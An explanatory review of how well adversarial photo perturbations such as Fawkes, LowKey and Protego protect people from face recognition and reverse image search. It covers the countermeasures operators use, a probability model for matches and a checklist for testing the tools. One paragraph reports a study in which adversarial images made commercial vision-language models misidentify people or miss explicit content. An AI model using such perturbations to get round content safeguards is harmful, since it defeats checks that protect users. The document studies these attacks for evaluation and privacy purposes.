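A copy-finding system compares fingerprints, which are embeddings that have to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. *ARIA* (2022) treats perturbing these fingerprints as an attack on systems that trace where a picture came from. An untargeted perturbation is meant only to stop the system from retrieving the correct original, which is also what a privacy-minded owner wants. *ARIA* also considers a second model that compares the query picture with a retrieved one and judges whether they are the same, edited or different. Fooling only that model doesn't keep the original out of the search results.

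No perturbation can stop an altered photo in the index from matching a search with the same file, because identical files have the same embedding and a cosine similarity of 1. Using one altered portrait on two accounts therefore leaves them linkable. Different pictures would be safer. Two differently altered copies of one picture might also work if the optimization moves their embeddings apart, as Protego does with photos of one face, but a second fingerprinting method could still match them. Owners may also need to keep the altered file to find stolen copies, because a search with the original could miss them.

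A search for similar pictures returns other photos of the same subject. Removing one photo from the results leaves the others, so a picture of a distinctive house may still lead to its address. Attacks such as QAIR can replace the whole list of results, but the new list may still include photos of the same subject.

Recent tests on commercial systems have used chat models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using public CLIP models and submitted them to six commercial vision-language models. Attacks meant to make a model misidentify a person or miss explicit content succeeded 22% to 100% of the time. These models answer questions about a picture and don't rank an index of images, so the results don't establish that an owner could keep copies of a picture out of a reverse image search. A test of that would have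 to check whether the search results still include any known copy or any page that identifies the subject.

### Why later models are a problem for published photos

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that protective perturbations can't protect people's privacy. Once a company has copied a photo, the owner can't change the perturbation in that copy, so the protection fails as soon as the company adopts a model that resists it. The copied photos stay useful for years, since photos of a person at 20 can still identify them at 30.

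The researchers tested Fawkes and LowKey on a dataset of over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one person altered every photo they published, and the system matched that person's unaltered photos to the nearest stored embedding. The main tests therefore apply to systems that index photos, not only to those that train on them. With an ordinary encoder, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

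An operator who knows about a tool can defeat it by running it on a public set of labeled faces, then fine-tuning the encoder to give the altered and unaltered versions of each photo similar embeddings. After this training, the encoder recognized users of Fawkes and LowKey as reliably as everyone else. A detector trained to identify altered photos achieved 99.8% precision and recall. An operator could use it to discard the altered photos of anyone who also has unaltered ones online.

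An operator who knows nothing about the tools can wait for a better encoder. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the encoder it targeted, but it failed on MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey still worked on MagFace, but on a version of CLIP fine-tuned for faces, it raised the error rate only from about 8% to 16%.

Updating Fawkes doesn't fix photos that are already online. When half of a person's photos were protected with its 2020 version and half with its 2021 version, the encoder that the 2021 version was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%.

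The evidence that perturbations in general weaken over time is more mixed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made perturbations against four image classifiers that were current in 2015 and tested them on later ones. A ResNet from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, and a vision transformer from 2020 classified 57% correctly. But the transformer's accuracy on clean pictures was 83%, so the old perturbations still lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Newer models tended to resist the perturbations better, but one from 2019 classified only 26% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 49% for a model from 2018.

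The objection applies less to queries, because a person can make a new perturbation for each search after the operator has chosen an encoder. This advantage disappears if the operator keeps the query and analyzes it again later.

### How the developers of the tools respond

Shan and colleagues had already conceded a year earlier that Fawkes was not future-proof and that a later workaround could expose photos it had already protected. They saw it as a first step. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told UChicago CS, his department's news page, that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would remain important in the long run.

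According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the developers also issued a fix for Fawkes in early 2021, when they reported signs that Microsoft had trained Azure against it. The University of Chicago reported that year that Wenger spoke of a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Azure. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say an arms race can't exist here, since each new version protects only new photos. The experiment with the two versions of Fawkes supports their argument.

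Wang and colleagues instead accept that fine-tuning an encoder on protected faces may weaken Protego, but consider it impractical for a large search engine because someone would have to label the faces by hand. This argument isn't convincing for a public tool. The operator in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' test trained on a public dataset that already came with names, so no scraped photos had to be labelled. Protego's code is also public, so an operator could make masks for celebrities and train on those. It isn't known whether that training would also work against other people's masks, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

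The objection rules out any promise of permanent protection. Protection may still make matching less likely for some months against systems that haven't adapted. The danger is that people will publish photos they would otherwise have kept private. Someone whose safety depends on not being found is better off not publishing the photo.

### When one photo is enough

A face search needs only one good match. Suppose an index holds ten photos of a person, and each altered photo has a probability q of matching a given query anyway. If the photos fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one match is

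P = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If one of the ten photos is unaltered and has a 90% chance of matching, and each of the nine altered photos independently matches with probability q, the chance that at least one photo matches is 1 − 0.1 × (1 − q)⁹.

| Failure rate per altered photo (q) | All ten altered | Nine altered, one not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 96.1% |
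| 20% | 89.3% | 98.7% |

If one photo is unaltered, even a perfect tool would leave a 90% chance of a match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues likewise found that a single unaltered photo was enough to defeat the tools they tested.

Results from LowKey can be used to check the formula. With an average of 17 full-size photos per person in the index, Amazon's top 50 included the right person for 32.5% of queries. If protection fails independently for each photo, this implies a failure rate of about 2.3% per photo, which predicts 10.9% for five photos, and Cherepanova and colleagues measured 11%. This one agreement doesn't prove independence, but it suggests that the formula can be a useful approximation when the encoder stays the same.

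The independence assumption is much less plausible when the encoder changes, because photos with the same mask will probably fail together if the new encoder resists that mask. If all ten fail or none do, the chance of a match is just q, the failure rate of each photo. Without any assumption about independence, the chance of a match for ten altered photos with the same failure rate lies between q and 10q (capped at 100%), so a 5% failure rate gives a chance between 5% and 50%.

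Putting LowKey's published percentages into the formula would count a person's indexed photos twice, because those percentages already cover all of them.

Many people already have unaltered photos online, and an operator could restrict the index to pictures that predate the protective tools. Shan and colleagues recommend that users remove name tags and limit unaltered photos as much as they can. They also tested a decoy account, whose pictures have embeddings close to the user's real face but carry another name. Without the decoy, Fawkes's protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were unaltered, but with the decoy it stayed above 87% until that share reached 31%. This test assumed that the user knew the tracker's encoder and that the tracker trained a classifier. In a search that returns a list of candidates, the unaltered photos could still appear alongside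 the decoys.

### Checking a tool before relying on it

A user or reviewer can run most of the necessary checks on open encoders, without sending photos to a search company:

1. Measure how often the encoder finds the person when no photo is altered. Repeat the search with altered photos in the index, as queries and in both places, and report the chance of at least one match as well as the recall.
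2. Use encoders that played no part in making the perturbation. Include one published after the tool and one from a different family, such as a CLIP model fine-tuned for faces.
3. Save the altered photo at its real size, pass it through the resizing and compression of the site where it will appear, and measure again.
4. Purify the photo with a generative model and see whether its embedding returns to the person's other photos. Then fine-tune an encoder on the tool's output, as an operator could.
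5. Show the altered photos at full size to people who don't know which ones have changed.

Compression alone is a weak test of these tools. Saving LowKey's pictures as JPEG files raised Amazon's top-50 recognition rate only from 2.4% to 3.8%, a far smaller loss of protection than with the full-size photos. Protego's recall hardly changed after blurring, median filtering, JPEG compression or resizing, but Wang and colleagues report no test with a generative purifier.

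The need to keep changes to a photograph inconspicuous limits how strong the protection can be. Cherepanova and colleagues report that both older tools leave noticeable marks, such as lines on the nose from Fawkes and spots on the skin from LowKey. When they raised LowKey's penalty for visible change from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's top-50 recognition rate rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. A reviewer should therefore check that the example pictures were made with the same settings used to measure the reported success rates.

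Results on live services should include the date, the size of the index and the number of people tested. The figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ come from papers published in 2020 and 2021, and Wang and colleagues report no live test of Protego. Fawkes was still available for download in early 2026, but BGR notes that its effect on newer AI products is unclear and suggests uploading a photo and its altered version to a chatbot. That test gives the company an unaltered copy of the photo, and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of whether a face search engine would find a match. Anyone testing a live service should use only photos that are already public.
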